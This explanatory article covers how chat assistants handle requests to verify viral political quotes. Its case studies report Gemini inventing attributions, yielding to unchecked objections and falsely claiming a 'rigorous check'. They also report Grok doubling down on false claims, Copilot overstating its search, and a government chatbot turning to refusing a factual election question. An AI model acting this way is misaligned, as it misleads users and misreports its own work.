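# How language models should handle requests to verify viral quotes from public officials

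## What checking a quote involves

A viral quote is a statement attributed to a named person that spreads on social media, usually as a screenshot, a short clip or a sentence in quotation marks. When that person holds or is running for public office, readers often want to know whether the quote is real before they believe or share it. For years they used search engines and fact-checking organisations such as Snopes, PolitiFact and Lead Stories in the United States. Many people now ask a chat assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok instead. These assistants run on large language models, which are systems that have learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it.

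Users usually ask about a quote in one line ("Did the vice president really post this?"), but answering well takes several checks against records that may be late, incomplete or wrong. Fact-checkers developed most of these checks before chat assistants existed, and their methods are a reasonable standard for assistants.

### Authenticity and truth

A quote is authentic if the official said or wrote the words, whether or not they are true. Snopes treats these as separate questions. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Snopes staff check only who wrote an opinion piece, because an opinion can't be proven false. The rating defined in Snopes' *Correct Attribution* likewise covers only whether the words are credited to the right person, so a false statement can receive it.

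It is easy to confuse whether a quote is authentic with whether it is true, as an example from the 2026 midterm campaign shows. On 5 August, Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the US Senate in Michigan, put out a statement calling his Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, "someone who believes America deserved 9/11." McCullough (2026), in *In Michigan Senate race, Mike Rogers falsely ties Abdul El-Sayed*, checked the claim for PolitiFact and gave it the site's lowest rating, Pants on Fire. Rogers did make the statement, so an assistant asked whether he said it should answer yes, then explain that the accusation is false. An assistant that finds PolitiFact's page could misread the rating next to Rogers's name and answer that he never said it. The same search can also return Lead Stories' "Fake Quote" label, which grades a quote's authenticity, whereas PolitiFact's rating here grades the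 truth of a claim.

### How a quote goes wrong

A fabricated quote is one the named person never said or wrote. On 8 November 2026, days after El-Sayed won the Michigan seat, an X user posted an image of what looked like a post by Vice President JD Vance. In it, Vance appeared to say he was "looking at every legal option" to avoid swearing El-Sayed into office. Lead Stories found no such post on Vance's account and no news report of one (*FAKE Post Attributed To JD Vance*, 2026).

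Later that month, another invented Vance statement circulated, an ultimatum to El-Sayed over a hijab mandate that was also invented. Lead Stories' *JD Vance Did NOT Issue An Ultimatum Over A Fake Hijab Mandate* (2026) identifies a false story from a satire account as the likely origin. Such satire is common enough that Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* has a category for it, which covers jokes that a reasonable user "would not immediately understand to be satirical." A screenshot can make the satire even harder to recognize by cutting off the account name. If a user then asks why Vance issued the ultimatum, an assistant that starts explaining his motives has accepted the false premise that he issued one.

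A misattributed quote is a real quote credited to the wrong person. Hasan Piker, a political streamer, said "America deserved 9/11" on a livestream in August 2019 and walked it back two days later. El-Sayed campaigned with Piker on 7 April 2026. McCullough records that El-Sayed told a Fox interviewer that same morning, "Of course I don't think 9/11 was justified." Rogers attributed the belief to El-Sayed without presenting the sentence as a direct quotation, but someone repeating the claim could easily add quotation marks.

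In October, a post on X attributed the same words to a Republican, Senator Katie Britt of Alabama. It described her as "stating that she thinks" America deserved 9/11 and included a clip in which she does speak the words. Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show Sen. Katie Britt Saying She Thinks* (2026) reports that she spoke them about seven minutes into an eleven-minute rally speech, while attacking El-Sayed for campaigning with "a man who said" it. This is a clipped quote, in which the words are exact but the missing context reverses their meaning.

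A quote can be clipped more than once. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, said the southern border should have "a giant welcome mat out front" and, in the same sentence, "a lock on the door." At a rally on 29 October 2026, Representative Brandon Gill repeated only the part about the mat. He added that the phrase was "a euphemism" for wanting to reopen the border and flood American communities with "some of the worst of the worst." The Republican Party's account on X then quoted Gill, with an ellipsis in place of the word "euphemism." Without that word, the flooding looks like part of what Talarico believes rather than Gill's interpretation of him. Lead Stories' *Post OMITS 'Lock On The Door' From James Talarico's 'Welcome Mat'* (2026) prints both versions, so readers can see both cuts.

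An altered quote changes the wording of a real statement but keeps the quotation marks. Often the change starts as an honest paraphrase. At his 1953 confirmation hearing for secretary of defense, Charles Wilson, the head of General Motors, told senators that for years he had thought "what was good for our country was good for General Motors, and vice versa." The popular version is that what is good for General Motors is good for the country, which is partly fair to him because he did say "vice versa." Translation can also alter a quote. In 2005 Iran's state broadcaster translated a line by President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad into English as a call for Israel to be "wiped off the map." A more literal version calls for the regime occupying Jerusalem to vanish from the page of time, and translators still argue over how much that changes the meaning.

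Editors can also change what a quote conveys without changing its words. Before the 2024 US election, the BBC broadcast a documentary that joined three quotes from Donald Trump's speech of 6 January 2021 into what appeared to be one. PBS reported that the quotes came from two parts of the speech, almost an hour apart. In the edited version, Trump seemed to urge supporters to march with him and "fight like hell." BBC News' *BBC apologises to Trump over Panorama edit but refuses to pay compensation* reproduces a correction in which the BBC accepted that its edit gave the impression of "a single continuous section of the speech." Trump sued for $10 billion. ABC News' *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed one claim in November 2026 and let the case go on. An assistant that looked up each fragment separately would have found all of them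 in the transcript and called the quote genuine.

Synthetic audio and video can imitate an official's voice or face. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire got phone calls in an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice, telling them to save their votes for November. Simpler edits can also mislead. A web-literacy course from Lumen Learning describes a video in which Trump seemed to be talking about Mecca because somebody had swapped the picture he was pointing to. He had been talking about the crowd at his inauguration.

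Public broadcasters who audit chatbots keep their own list of quotation errors, and the categories in any such list can overlap. A quote can pass one check and fail another. Some absurd quotes are real. Snopes confirmed that Senator Ted Cruz told a committee hearing "Let's stop attacking pedophiles", reportedly a slip of the tongue. An assistant that judged by plausibility would have called that quote a fake.

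### The fact-checker's steps

A checker first copies out the exact words from the post or screenshot, along with the date, place and occasion if the post gives any, and decides which claim to test. Snopes' *Fact Check Ratings* explains that each rating evaluates only the specific wording of the "Claim" line at the head of the article. In the Britt case, for example, it is true that Britt spoke the words "America deserved 9/11" but false that she said she thinks America deserved it.

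Next, the checker looks for the quote's earliest appearance. Snopes describes authenticating quotes as "a process of elimination" in which its staff search websites, books, periodicals and archives for where and when the passage appeared before, and under whose name. The search may confirm the attribution or lead to a different author. If a line credited to a long-dead figure has no trace before the internet, Snopes takes that as a strong sign of a fabrication or a modern misattribution. A missing record is weaker evidence against a quote from a senator's speech at a county fair last night than against one credited to Thomas Jefferson, whose papers scholars have studied for two centuries.

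Dates can also rule out a supposed source. In the Talarico case, Lead Stories found the claim online from at least 3 March 2026 and says the interview clip it transcribes was uploaded on 27 September. Given those dates, the clip cannot be the source of the claim. Talarico has used the line more than once, including on his campaign website, and a checker who stopped at the first matching video would have named the wrong occasion.

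*PolitiFact's checklist for thorough fact-checking* (Holan, 2022) covers how to search. Angie Drobnic Holan, then PolitiFact's editor, advises looking first for earlier fact checks, whose sources a checker can then confirm independently. After a basic web search, the checker searches for an exact phrase or within a single site, using more than one search engine and several sets of terms. Images need a reverse image search, which finds other copies of the same picture. Some material is available only in specialised databases or behind paywalls. A checker can look for pages that are no longer online in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which keeps dated copies of websites.

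The goal is to find the primary record, meaning a full recording, an official transcript or the original post, where anyone can check the words directly. PolitiFact's sourcing rules, in WRAL's *Our on-the-record sourcing*, state that "it's not sufficient for us to get something second-hand." The Internet Archive's TV News Archive lets people search television broadcasts by phrase. Lumen Learning found the original of the Mecca video there by searching for Trump's words "tremendous sea of love."

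After finding the record, the checker reads what comes before and after the quote. No fixed amount of context is always enough. The Talarico quote left out the second half of the sentence, and the Britt quote left out the setup that came before it. Catching the BBC's splice required comparing parts of the speech almost an hour apart.

Then the checker asks the speaker's office. Holan puts this step first, because PolitiFact mostly checks politicians' factual claims and wants to know what evidence they have. When McCullough asked the Rogers campaign, it sent clips of El-Sayed declining to disavow Piker, which showed that the accusation was based on that and not on anything El-Sayed had said about 9/11. For a disputed quote, the office's reply is useful but doesn't settle the question, because an embarrassed politician has reason to deny a real one. According to WRAL, PolitiFact's rule is to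 independently verify whatever a campaign or official tells its reporters. A chat assistant usually cannot call a press office, but it can look for a published confirmation or denial, and it should tell the user when it has found neither.

A check ends with a verdict and its sources. In a video for the National Press Foundation, Holan called transparency "one of the hallmarks of fact-checking", and every check includes a list of sources or footnotes so that readers can go to the originals. Lead Stories also saves archived copies of the posts and pages it links to, including its own search results. The final item on Holan's checklist is for checkers to ask themselves what else there is and where they haven't looked.

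### The records, and how they fail

All of these steps work only if a primary record exists and the checker can access it. Access to records of the US president's remarks became harder in May 2025, when the White House removed the transcripts of Trump's remarks from its website. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump transcripts removed from White House website*, it kept only the transcript of his second inaugural address and replaced the others with videos. Staff still transcribe the remarks privately. Press secretary Karoline Leavitt defended the change by saying that anyone in the world could watch the remarks on the site.

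Freespoke's *White House Removes Official Trump Transcripts From its Website* reports that a White House official told NBC News people would get a more accurate sense of Trump from watching and listening than from reading. The official also said the switch away from transcripts would bring "consistency" to the website. Latin Times reported that aides spoke of a "full and complete representation" of how the president communicates.

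For one disputed line, a recording is better evidence than a transcript. But nobody can search an untranscribed video by phrase, so a person or a text-searching assistant with a quote and no date would not know which video to check. The video collection was also incomplete. Erie News Now's *The curious case of Trump’s disappearing media transcripts* pointed out that some of Trump's remarks were not on the site in any form, and The Daily Beast counted at least two Oval Office meetings with world leaders whose recordings were missing.

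Private archives fill much of the gap. *As Trump's White House Purges Public Records*, de Guzman's guide for Time, lists several. The transcription company Rev keeps a free, searchable library of Trump's public appearances. Trump's Truth, a project of a group founded by Republican opponents of Trump, checks his Truth Social account for new posts every few minutes and saves them in case he deletes them. That makes it a natural place to check a screenshot of a supposed Trump post.

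For spoken remarks, the most useful substitute is probably Factbase. A Virginia couple started it in 2017, and the news outlet Roll Call now hosts it. It gives a start and end time for each speaker's turn, so a reader can find the matching part of the recording. It was still adding transcripts in autumn 2026. Roll Call's *Donald Trump Speaks with Reporters After AI Luncheon* (2026) covers a session on 29 September with more than half a dozen speakers and over 6,000 words.

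Factbase makes mistakes, though, including naming the wrong speaker, which matters a great deal when checking a quote. Roll Call's *Donald Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026) covers an exchange of 27 July. A turn under Trump's name, from 37 to 59 seconds in, ends with "How much patience do you have left with Iran, sir?" The next turn, also under Trump's name, begins with "I have plenty of time." The question is almost certainly a reporter's, but a phrase search would find it on a respected site with Trump as the speaker, and a checker could correct the error only from the recording. Elsewhere on the page, a reporter's words appear only as "[Inaudible]".

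Senate Democrats also publish transcripts of Trump's remarks, in protest at the White House's decision. Their entries run to at least 3 January 2026. They copy the transcripts from Factbase, including any errors, so an assistant that finds the same sentence on both sites may wrongly count them as two independent sources.

The Office of the Federal Register, part of the National Archives, still publishes an official text of the president's remarks in its Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents. *Remarks at the White House Correspondents' Association Dinner* (Office of the Federal Register, 2026), an entry dated 24 July, shows that the series continued well after the White House stopped posting its own transcripts. The American Presidency Project, an archive at the University of California, Santa Barbara, waits for the compilation before it posts such texts. *Remarks with Elon Musk and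 an Exchange with Reporters* (2025), its page for a May 2025 event, puts the wait at about six weeks. By then, most people who wondered about a remark have stopped asking. Lead Stories, by comparison, published its check of the fake Vance post two days after the post appeared, and its Talarico check after one day.

Official transcripts can also be unreliable. In October 2024, Biden appeared to call Trump's supporters "garbage". The White House transcript had "supporter's", with an apostrophe, which changed the meaning to garbage belonging to one supporter. The Washington Examiner reported that press aides had made the change without consulting the nonpartisan stenographers. The recording can't settle the dispute because the two words sound the same. To answer honestly, a model should give the words as heard, describe the dispute over the apostrophe, and say who changed the transcript.

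Parliaments usually do better, since they keep permanent reporting staff. Hansard, the official report of debates in the British Parliament, goes online within hours. It is substantially verbatim: its reporters drop repetitions and correct obvious slips but leave out nothing that adds to the meaning. Members may suggest corrections, which the editors accept only if they do not change the sense of what was said. Small differences between Hansard and a video are therefore normal and do not indicate forgery. A minister who gave the House wrong information can publish a formal correction but cannot rewrite the speech. The US Congressional Record needs more care, because members of Congress can insert remarks they never delivered aloud.

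### Where an assistant's answer comes from

An assistant can answer from what its model learned in training or from documents it looks up at the time. A model answering from memory has no archive to consult. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights to make the model better at predicting text, and its recall of quotes is a by-product. The model may reproduce a famous line perfectly, or it may equally reproduce a famous misquotation. The popular version of Wilson's remark, for example, appears in far more texts than the one he gave the senators.

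A model's memory also ends at its knowledge cutoff, the date after which it has no training data, and coverage of the last months before that date tends to be thin. A model with a cutoff in the summer of 2026 might identify El-Sayed as a candidate but have no record that he won. Asked about the Vance post, and with no way to search, it could wrongly answer that there is no Senator-elect El-Sayed to swear in. Its conclusion that the post is fake would be correct, but its reason would be worthless. For any quote from the past few weeks, memory can supply little more than background.

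In retrieval, the assistant searches for documents and reads them before it answers. The model turns the user's question into one or more search queries, and a search engine returns a ranked list of pages. The software then copies text from some of those pages into the model's input, and the model uses it to write an answer. Things can go wrong at each stage. The model may paraphrase the quote in its query, although the exact words are the best thing to search for. The top results may be reposts of the claim. The software may copy only an extract and leave out a nearby sentence that changes the quote's meaning.

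Even a word-for-word match can mislead. Lead Stories' article on the fake Vance post includes the full text so readers can see the claim being checked. An assistant that found the quote on this reputable site and stopped reading would wrongly conclude that it was real.

Assistants that use retrieval usually attach citations, which are links to the pages behind particular statements. A working link is valuable because it lets the user check the source, but it doesn't guarantee citation support, meaning that the page contains what the answer attributes to it. Somebody has to open the page to confirm that. Without retrieval, the model can even produce a plausible web address for a page that never existed. A page can also fully support the answer and still be wrong, as Factbase's page is about Iran and patience. For a disputed quote, the most useful citation leads to the primary record at the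 right minute or paragraph, with enough of the surrounding passage for the user to judge the meaning. If the assistant could reach only a news report or a copy of a transcript, it should say so, because that limits how confident it can sound (its calibration) and may mean it has to leave the question open (abstention).

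## Four documented requests, step by step

Journalists have described a few requests to chat assistants in enough detail to compare the answers with the record. Jon Wiener's was the closest to an ordinary quote check, since he wanted to find out who said a line he had saved. The others concern one official's account of another's words, a prime minister's right to his title, and whether a president's claims were true. An assistant that checks quotes has to handle all these kinds of request, because a viral post usually names a speaker, gives the speaker a title and makes a claim.

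### An unsigned line about Minnesota

In *Adventures With AI*, Wiener (2026), a contributing editor of The Nation, recounts asking Google's Gemini "Who said that?" about a passage he had saved without noting its source. According to the passage, Minnesota had "shifted the political landscape in unfathomable ways, without one television ad", through years of organizing, the defence of neighbours and nonviolent protest. Wiener took it to be about Minneapolis, which had forced Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency, to end its operations there in February 2026.

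Gemini answered that Bruce Springsteen had spoken the line on 29 March at the flagship No Kings rally in St. Paul, part of a series of national protests against the Trump administration. The rally was actually on 28 March. Wiener had watched the livestream and didn't remember the line, so he went back to the video, didn't find it, and told Gemini. The reply began "You are absolutely right to catch that" and attributed the line to Senator Bernie Sanders, who it said had used it to explain why the movement chose Minnesota for its main event. Wiener checked and replied that Sanders hadn't said it either. Gemini then named the writer Naomi Klein, at the same rally. When Wiener pointed out that Klein was not in St. Paul, Gemini named Ezra Levin, co-executive director of Indivisible, a group behind the rallies. It now claimed, in effect, that Levin "wrote and posted" the line rather than speaking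 it, but it didn't provide the post.

All four names were plausible, and most came with details that made them seem researched, such as an occasion or a reason for the remark. Wiener doesn't mention a link in any of the replies. When he asked for a source, Gemini withdrew Levin's name too, admitted to "hallucinating" (making things up) and asked him for more context. Asking for context was reasonable, but Gemini should have done it before giving four wrong names.

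Wiener then guessed that the line had not come from the St. Paul rally. Gemini treated the guess as a correction. It apologized for connecting the line with a No Kings rally and again attributed it to Klein, now at a benefit for a movement called Take Back the Land, in connection with protests against the Line 3 oil pipeline. The reply ended with "I'm glad we finally got to the actual source." Wiener saw that this made no sense, since the Line 3 protests took place in 2021 and failed to stop the pipeline. He asked for the source again. After what it called "a rigorous check", Gemini answered that no such quote existed from Klein, Springsteen or Sanders. It added that the 2026 rally with Springsteen had never happened and belonged to a "hypothetical or 'future' scenario".

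The rally did happen. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *‘In 2026, inspiration lives in Minnesota’* (2026), dated the same day, reports more than 100,000 people at the State Capitol and includes the speech Attorney General Keith Ellison gave there. Walsh (2026), in *Joy, Healing, and the Resolve to Keep Fighting*, reported from St. Paul that about 200,000 came. The crowd estimates differ widely, but either source would have been enough to stop Gemini from denying the event. Gemini may have been answering from memory, with a knowledge cutoff before 2026. Wiener's account is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

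He had checked the Springsteen attribution against video, which is strong evidence, but his doubt about the rally was a hunch, and he presented it as one. Gemini accepted both objections, and nothing in its replies suggests that it checked the video, the speakers' list or anything else first. Someone who had objected to a correct attribution might well have got the same apology and a new, wrong name. Developers can train models not to give way under pressure like this. A user can partly guard against it by asking "What is your source?" instead of "Isn't that wrong?", because the first question doesn't suggest an answer. Asking for a source made Gemini drop Levin, and later Klein, in Wiener's conversation.

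Wiener next tried the free version of Microsoft's Copilot. It replied that "no verifiable source exists" for the quote and that there was "no record anywhere" of the sentence or anything close to it, including in news, transcripts, archives, social media, academic sources and the movement's own communications. No search covers all of those. Many newsletters go only to subscribers, and nobody has transcribed most speeches. Copilot's claim was also very probably false, because Wiener had saved the passage from somewhere a couple of weeks earlier.

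Claude, also in its free version, answered, "I was not able to find the specific quote you're referencing." Claude was in a position to say this because it was describing its own search. How much a failed search should count against a quote depends on how likely the search was to find a real one. Claude went slightly too far when it added that the wording did not appear in "any of the major sources" on the events in Minnesota, which it is unlikely to have read in full. It then suggested why the search might have failed. Wiener might have the wrong name or be paraphrasing from memory. The line might come from social media, a speech or a newsletter, which are harder to trace than a published article. Or an AI tool might have invented the quote, and people might have passed it on as real.

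Wiener liked this answer best, and it was the best of the three, but it could have been more useful. Claude did not list the searches it had run, so Wiener could not tell which ones were left to try. Its first suggestion also did not fit well with what he knew, since he was quoting from saved text, not from memory.

He also asked the chatbots why they make things up. Claude answered that language models "don't 'look things up'", although it had earlier reported looking and finding nothing. Gemini compared its own behaviour to that of a "stochastic parrot", a term for a system that strings together probable words without understanding them, which comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. Wiener enjoyed that reply, but it isn't evidence about what went wrong, because a chatbot produces an account of its own mistake in the same way as it produced the mistake. Gemini had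 already described one of its wrong answers as the result of a rigorous check.

Wiener's article does not identify who said the quote, and searching part of the web for the exact wording does not turn up the source. The day after the article came out, Wiener interviewed Deepak Bhargava, president of the Freedom Together Foundation, on his podcast about the same subject. The episode, *Minnesota Changed Everything*, discusses Minnesota's resistance to ICE as a model for a national movement. Bhargava also writes public letters for the foundation, and one from March 2026 praises the thousands of Americans who have "stood up and spoken up for justice" over immigration (Bhargava, 2026, *President's Letters*). The subject and date both fit, but they do not prove that the quote is Bhargava's. An assistant that found these pages should suggest the letters as a place to look without attributing the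 quote to anyone.

Gemini's first answer would have been better if it had started with a search for a distinctive phrase in quotation marks, such as "one poll-tested message". If that failed, Gemini could have replied in three sentences: "I searched for these phrases and found no page that contains them. The line may come from a newsletter, a post or a talk that my search doesn't reach. Do you remember which app or device you saved it on?" The last question matters because Wiener's browser history or inbox was probably a better place to look than anything Gemini could search.

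### Whether Trump had listed Rubio's war aims

Wiener knew he was missing a source, but that gap is harder to notice when an official supplies one. On 30 March 2026, a month after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told George Stephanopoulos of ABC's Good Morning America that the operation had four objectives and that Trump "laid them out on the first night of the operation". Fast Company's *4 AI chatbots tried to fact-check Rubio on Iran. They couldn’t agree* (2026) reports that Grok, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT gave four different answers when asked about this. The point was politically sensitive because the White House did not want to appear to have reduced its aims to leave the war sooner.

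Grok answered yes, according to Fast Company, and said Rubio had "confirmed today" that Trump "laid out these exact four objectives". This is circular, because Grok was asked whether Rubio's account was right and cited that same account as evidence. The reply ended with "We're on pace or ahead of schedule", repeating Rubio's own claim and keeping his "we".

Checking the claim takes two documents. The U.S. Department of State's *Secretary of State Marco Rubio with George Stephanopoulos* (2026) is the official transcript of the interview. The Associated Press' *Trump urges Iranians to ‘take over your government’* (2026) prints the full text of the eight-minute video that Trump posted on 28 February. Trump states aims in the video without numbering them, and they only partly match Rubio's.

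| Subject | Trump's address, 28 February | Rubio's list, 30 March |
|---|---|---|
| Air force | Not mentioned | First on the list: "the destruction of their air force" |
| Navy | "annihilate their navy" | Destroy it |
| Missiles | "destroy their missiles" | "severe diminishing" of the ability to launch them |
| Factories | "raze their missile industry to the ground" | Destroy the factories, so that Iran can't make more missiles and drones |
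| Allied armed groups | Stop them from destabilizing the region and attacking US forces | Not on the list |
| Nuclear weapons | Ensure that Iran never obtains one | The purpose behind the four objectives |
| Iran's government | Tells Iranians to take it over "when we are finished" | Not on the list |

A good answer would therefore be "partly". In his address, Trump named the navy, the missiles and the missile industry. He did not mention Iran's air force, and he included the armed groups, which Rubio left off his list. The answer should also cite the address, since Trump could have said something else that night. A user who wants only a yes or no may find this fussy, but the address does not support the claim of "these exact four objectives".

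In the interview transcript, Rubio described the objectives three times in a few minutes. His first list included the navy, the missile launchers and the defence industry but not the air force, which appeared in his second answer and came first in his third. An assistant that retrieved only an extract could quote him accurately and still mislead users about how settled the list was.

Secondary accounts of the same interview also differ from the official text. *Rubio on Objectives in Iran* (2026), published by the military affairs website Small Wars Journal, quotes the list with small, harmless changes in wording. Further down, it quotes a threat to "completely obliterate" Iran's power plants and oil wells without naming the speaker, and almost everything else it quotes is Rubio's. The State Department's transcript attributes those words to Stephanopoulos, who was describing a post Trump had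 published minutes earlier. If a user asked whether Rubio had made the threat, an assistant could say yes and link to the article, which seems to support that answer. The official transcript would be a better citation, and would change the answer to no.

### Grok and the prime minister of Canada

In November 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, told several users that "Mark Carney has never been Prime Minister." Carney had held the office since the spring, having won the leadership of the governing Liberal Party in March, and his party won the general election on 28 April. When users objected, Grok answered, "My previous response is accurate." It corrected itself only after several prompts. The Canadian Press, a news agency, checked the exchange in *X’s AI chatbot claims Carney isn’t PM, Russian video set in Toronto* (rdnewsNOW, 2025).

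This is a false debunk, meaning the assistant declared something genuine to be false. It matters for quotes because the speaker's title is often part of the claim. If a user had asked that week whether Prime Minister Carney really made some remark about tariffs, an assistant that thought the title was false could have rejected a real quote. Similarly, an assistant unaware of El-Sayed's election might reject a post about swearing him in. A false debunk can also do damage that a wrong attribution does not, since the user may then accuse an honest person of spreading a fake.

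The cause is uncertain, but it may just be a knowledge cutoff before March 2025. Old data would still justify only a dated statement, such as "he was not prime minister as of my last information", and not the word "never". Checking the prime minister's official website would have settled the matter, and an assistant should make that kind of check whenever an answer depends on who holds an office now.

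Grok made a second mistake in the same weeks. A user asked where a video of hospital workers restraining and hitting a patient in a lift had been filmed. Grok placed it at Toronto General Hospital in May 2020 and tied it to a real case, the death of a patient named Danielle Stephanie Warriner after an encounter with security staff. Another user asked why the uniforms had Russian writing on them if this was Canada. This was a useful objection because it pointed to evidence visible in the video. Grok replied that the uniforms were "standard green attire" for the Toronto hospital's security staff and called the scene a "fully Canadian event".

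The Canadian Press ran a reverse image search on a still from the video, an ordinary step in Holan's checklist. The search led to Russian news reports from August 2021 that placed the incident in Yaroslavl, where a psychiatric hospital had fired two employees over it. Grok had linked a real Canadian death to a Russian video, then explained away the detail that revealed the mistake.

Gemini gave in to Wiener's hunch, and Grok kept its answer despite lettering that anyone could read. Both faults have the same remedy. When a user objects, the assistant should consider what the objection adds, check it against the record, and report what it finds. Sometimes it will need to correct its answer. Otherwise, it should repeat the answer and show the source so the user can see why it hasn't changed.

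Vered Shwartz, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told The Canadian Press that models may double down because they have learned from the argumentative style common online. She added that some companies may also tune their chatbots to sound more authoritative or more deferential. Users then think, in her words, "Oh, it doubled down so it must be confident." She concluded that language models have "no capability" of fact-checking. That is fair for a model working from memory but too strong for an assistant that uses retrieval, which can find a transcript and compare the words, though its reliability at this needs to be tested.

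### The America.gov chatbot

On 29 September 2026 the US government launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot meant to simplify access to federal information and services. Trump called it "damn good". Within hours people were asking the chatbot about Trump's claims, and it was contradicting him. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, compares the chatbot's answers on the first two days.

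On the first day, the chatbot answered a question about widespread fraud in the 2020 election by citing federal assessments, which "did not find fraud at a scale that changed the outcome". That is accurate but answers a slightly different question, since widespread fraud could in principle leave the outcome unchanged. It also said Joe Biden had won. Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026) adds that the chatbot correctly noted Trump's criminal indictments and the constitutional bar on electing him to a third term. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in an early analysis that the chatbot's answers were generally "evidence-based" and "backed by government records".

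A day later AFP reported a different reply to the same question about fraud: "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." The chatbot still answered a question about Trump's claim that the country had the "worst inflation" ever under Biden, saying that the official consumer price record did not support the claim.

Nobody outside the project has shown why the answer changed. AFP wrote that it was unclear whether the administration had altered the chatbot's settings. The new reply reads like a rule about a topic, which an operator can add in minutes by editing the instructions the model receives with each question. A separate filter or a change of model could have the same effect. Chance is also possible, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, and AFP does not report how many times anyone asked. Repeating the question fifty times on each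 day would have made chance easy to rule out, but it would not have shown whether anyone ordered a change, or who.

The White House did not explain the change. It told US media that the site would "continue to be updated" to provide "the most accurate and reliable federal information and resources". CNN's fact-checker Daniel Dale had received a very similar statement on 29 September, which also promised "more features". According to Raw Story, the official who sent it also told him that "the President and Administration have been clear about issues surrounding the 2020 election". Dale received that remark on the afternoon of the launch, before the reported change, so it can't be a comment on the change. It does show that the White House knew about the contradiction and disagreed with the chatbot. Neither report describes what the White House did next, if anything.

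The second day's reply is a refusal rather than an abstention. An assistant abstains when it tries to settle the question and then reports that the evidence falls short. Here, the federal assessments that supported the first answer were still available the next day. A user who saw only the second answer could conclude that the question was a matter of opinion.

There is a case for some limit like this. A site that helps people deal with federal services has good reason to stay out of campaigns, and a government chatbot that gave opinions about elections would worry people of every party. But federal agencies' conclusions about an election are a matter of record, as are the inflation figures the chatbot continued to provide. If the operator wanted to keep elections off the site, a better reply would have said that the service does not answer questions about past elections and told the user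 where to find the official assessments and results.

People were asking this chatbot to check claims made by the office that runs it. PolitiFact's rule that reporters must independently verify what officials tell them also applies to the chatbot's answers, whether or not they contradict the president.

The chatbot's answers from the first day are now quotes that need checking themselves. Senator Adam Schiff posted a screenshot of its statement about Biden's victory and called it "a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration". Anyone who doubts the screenshot can't check it by asking America.gov again, because the answer may have changed. Failing to reproduce a chatbot's answer is weak evidence that the answer was fake. A dated copy saved at the time, or a news report from the same day, is much better evidence of what the chatbot said.

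### How often it happens

These cases don't show how common such errors are, because journalists write about a chatbot when it does something odd. If Gemini had told Wiener at once that it couldn't find the line, he would have had much less of a story, and the many people who got a sensible answer that week had no reason to publish it. The Canadian Press reported "several" wrong replies from Grok about Carney but didn't say how many people had asked about him and got a correct one.

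The cases are not a fair comparison between products either. Wiener challenged Gemini's attributions or asked for their sources six times. He does not report challenging Copilot or Claude over the quote, so nobody knows whether they would have kept to their first answers. He also does not name the versions he used, and companies change the models behind these products often, so the same test could give different results a few months later.

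Scale makes anecdotes even harder to interpret. Wiener notes that Google claims 750 million monthly users for Gemini. If only one user in ten thousand had a conversation like his in a given month, that would be 75,000 people, easily enough for every magazine in the country to find an example. Magazine coverage would look much the same if the rate were one in five. To estimate how common these conversations are, somebody has to choose the questions before seeing any answers, put them to each assistant in the same words, and count the good answers along with the bad.

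## How sure an assistant can be when it finds no record

A failed search is strong evidence against a quote attributed to a televised speech, but almost no evidence against one attributed to a private dinner, where even a real quote may have left no record.

### The arithmetic of a failed search

When an assistant finds no record of a quote, the chance that the quote is real depends on how likely it was to be real before the search and how likely the search was to find a record if it was. Suppose users ask about 1,000 quotes from televised speeches, half of them real, and the assistant finds records for 95% of the real ones. It misses 25 real quotes and finds nothing for the 500 fakes, so 25 of its 525 failed searches, about 5%, involve a real quote. Now suppose the quotes come from private events, where the assistant might find records for only 20% of the real ones. It misses 400 real quotes,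 so 400 of its 900 failed searches, about 44%, involve a real quote.

The general formula comes from Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence:

chance that the quote is real after a failed search = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

| Chance before the search (p) | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 4% | under 1% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 29% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 88% | 78% | 31% |

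An assistant has to estimate both numbers, and it has little evidence for p. Plausibility is a poor guide, as Senator Cruz's real remark about pedophiles shows. Who posted the quote, and whether the post gives a date and place, probably help more. An assistant should avoid setting p close to 0 or 1, because a wrong p can move the answer from 5% to 31% even after an excellent search.

An assistant can use the record of its own searches to estimate r, the chance that a search would find the quote if it were real. Paraphrasing the quote in the query lowers r, and so does reading only an extract of each page. The official text of a presidential remark takes about six weeks to appear, so r is much lower for a search the next morning than for the same search two months later. A second search helps only if it could succeed where the first one failed. Two independent searches with r = 0.6 would together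 find 84% of real quotes, but if nobody has transcribed the video, ten text searches are no better than one. When Copilot told Wiener there was "no record anywhere" of his line, it answered as if r were 1, whereas Claude's "I was not able to find" allowed for the possibility that the search had missed a real quote.

The formula assumes that a fake quote never yields a record that looks genuine, but some do. Factbase put a reporter's question under Trump's name, and Lead Stories printed the full text of the fake Vance post to debunk it. Let f be the chance that a search for a fake turns up something the assistant accepts as a record. The last term of the formula, 1 − p, then becomes (1 − p)(1 − f). With f = 0.2, the figure for the televised speech rises only from 5% to 6%. For the private event it rises from 44% to 50%, the same as before the search, so finding no record there is not evidence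 either way.

False records reduce certainty more when a search finds a record than when it finds none. Without them, any record would prove the quote real. With f = 0.2, finding a record makes the televised quote 83% likely to be real and the private one 50%. An assistant therefore has to examine any record it finds as carefully as it interprets the absence of one.

### From "not found" to "fabricated"

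If an assistant calls quotes fake when each has a 5% chance of being real, about one in twenty of those verdicts would be wrong. An assistant should call a quote fabricated only when it has evidence that it would hardly ever see if the quote were real.

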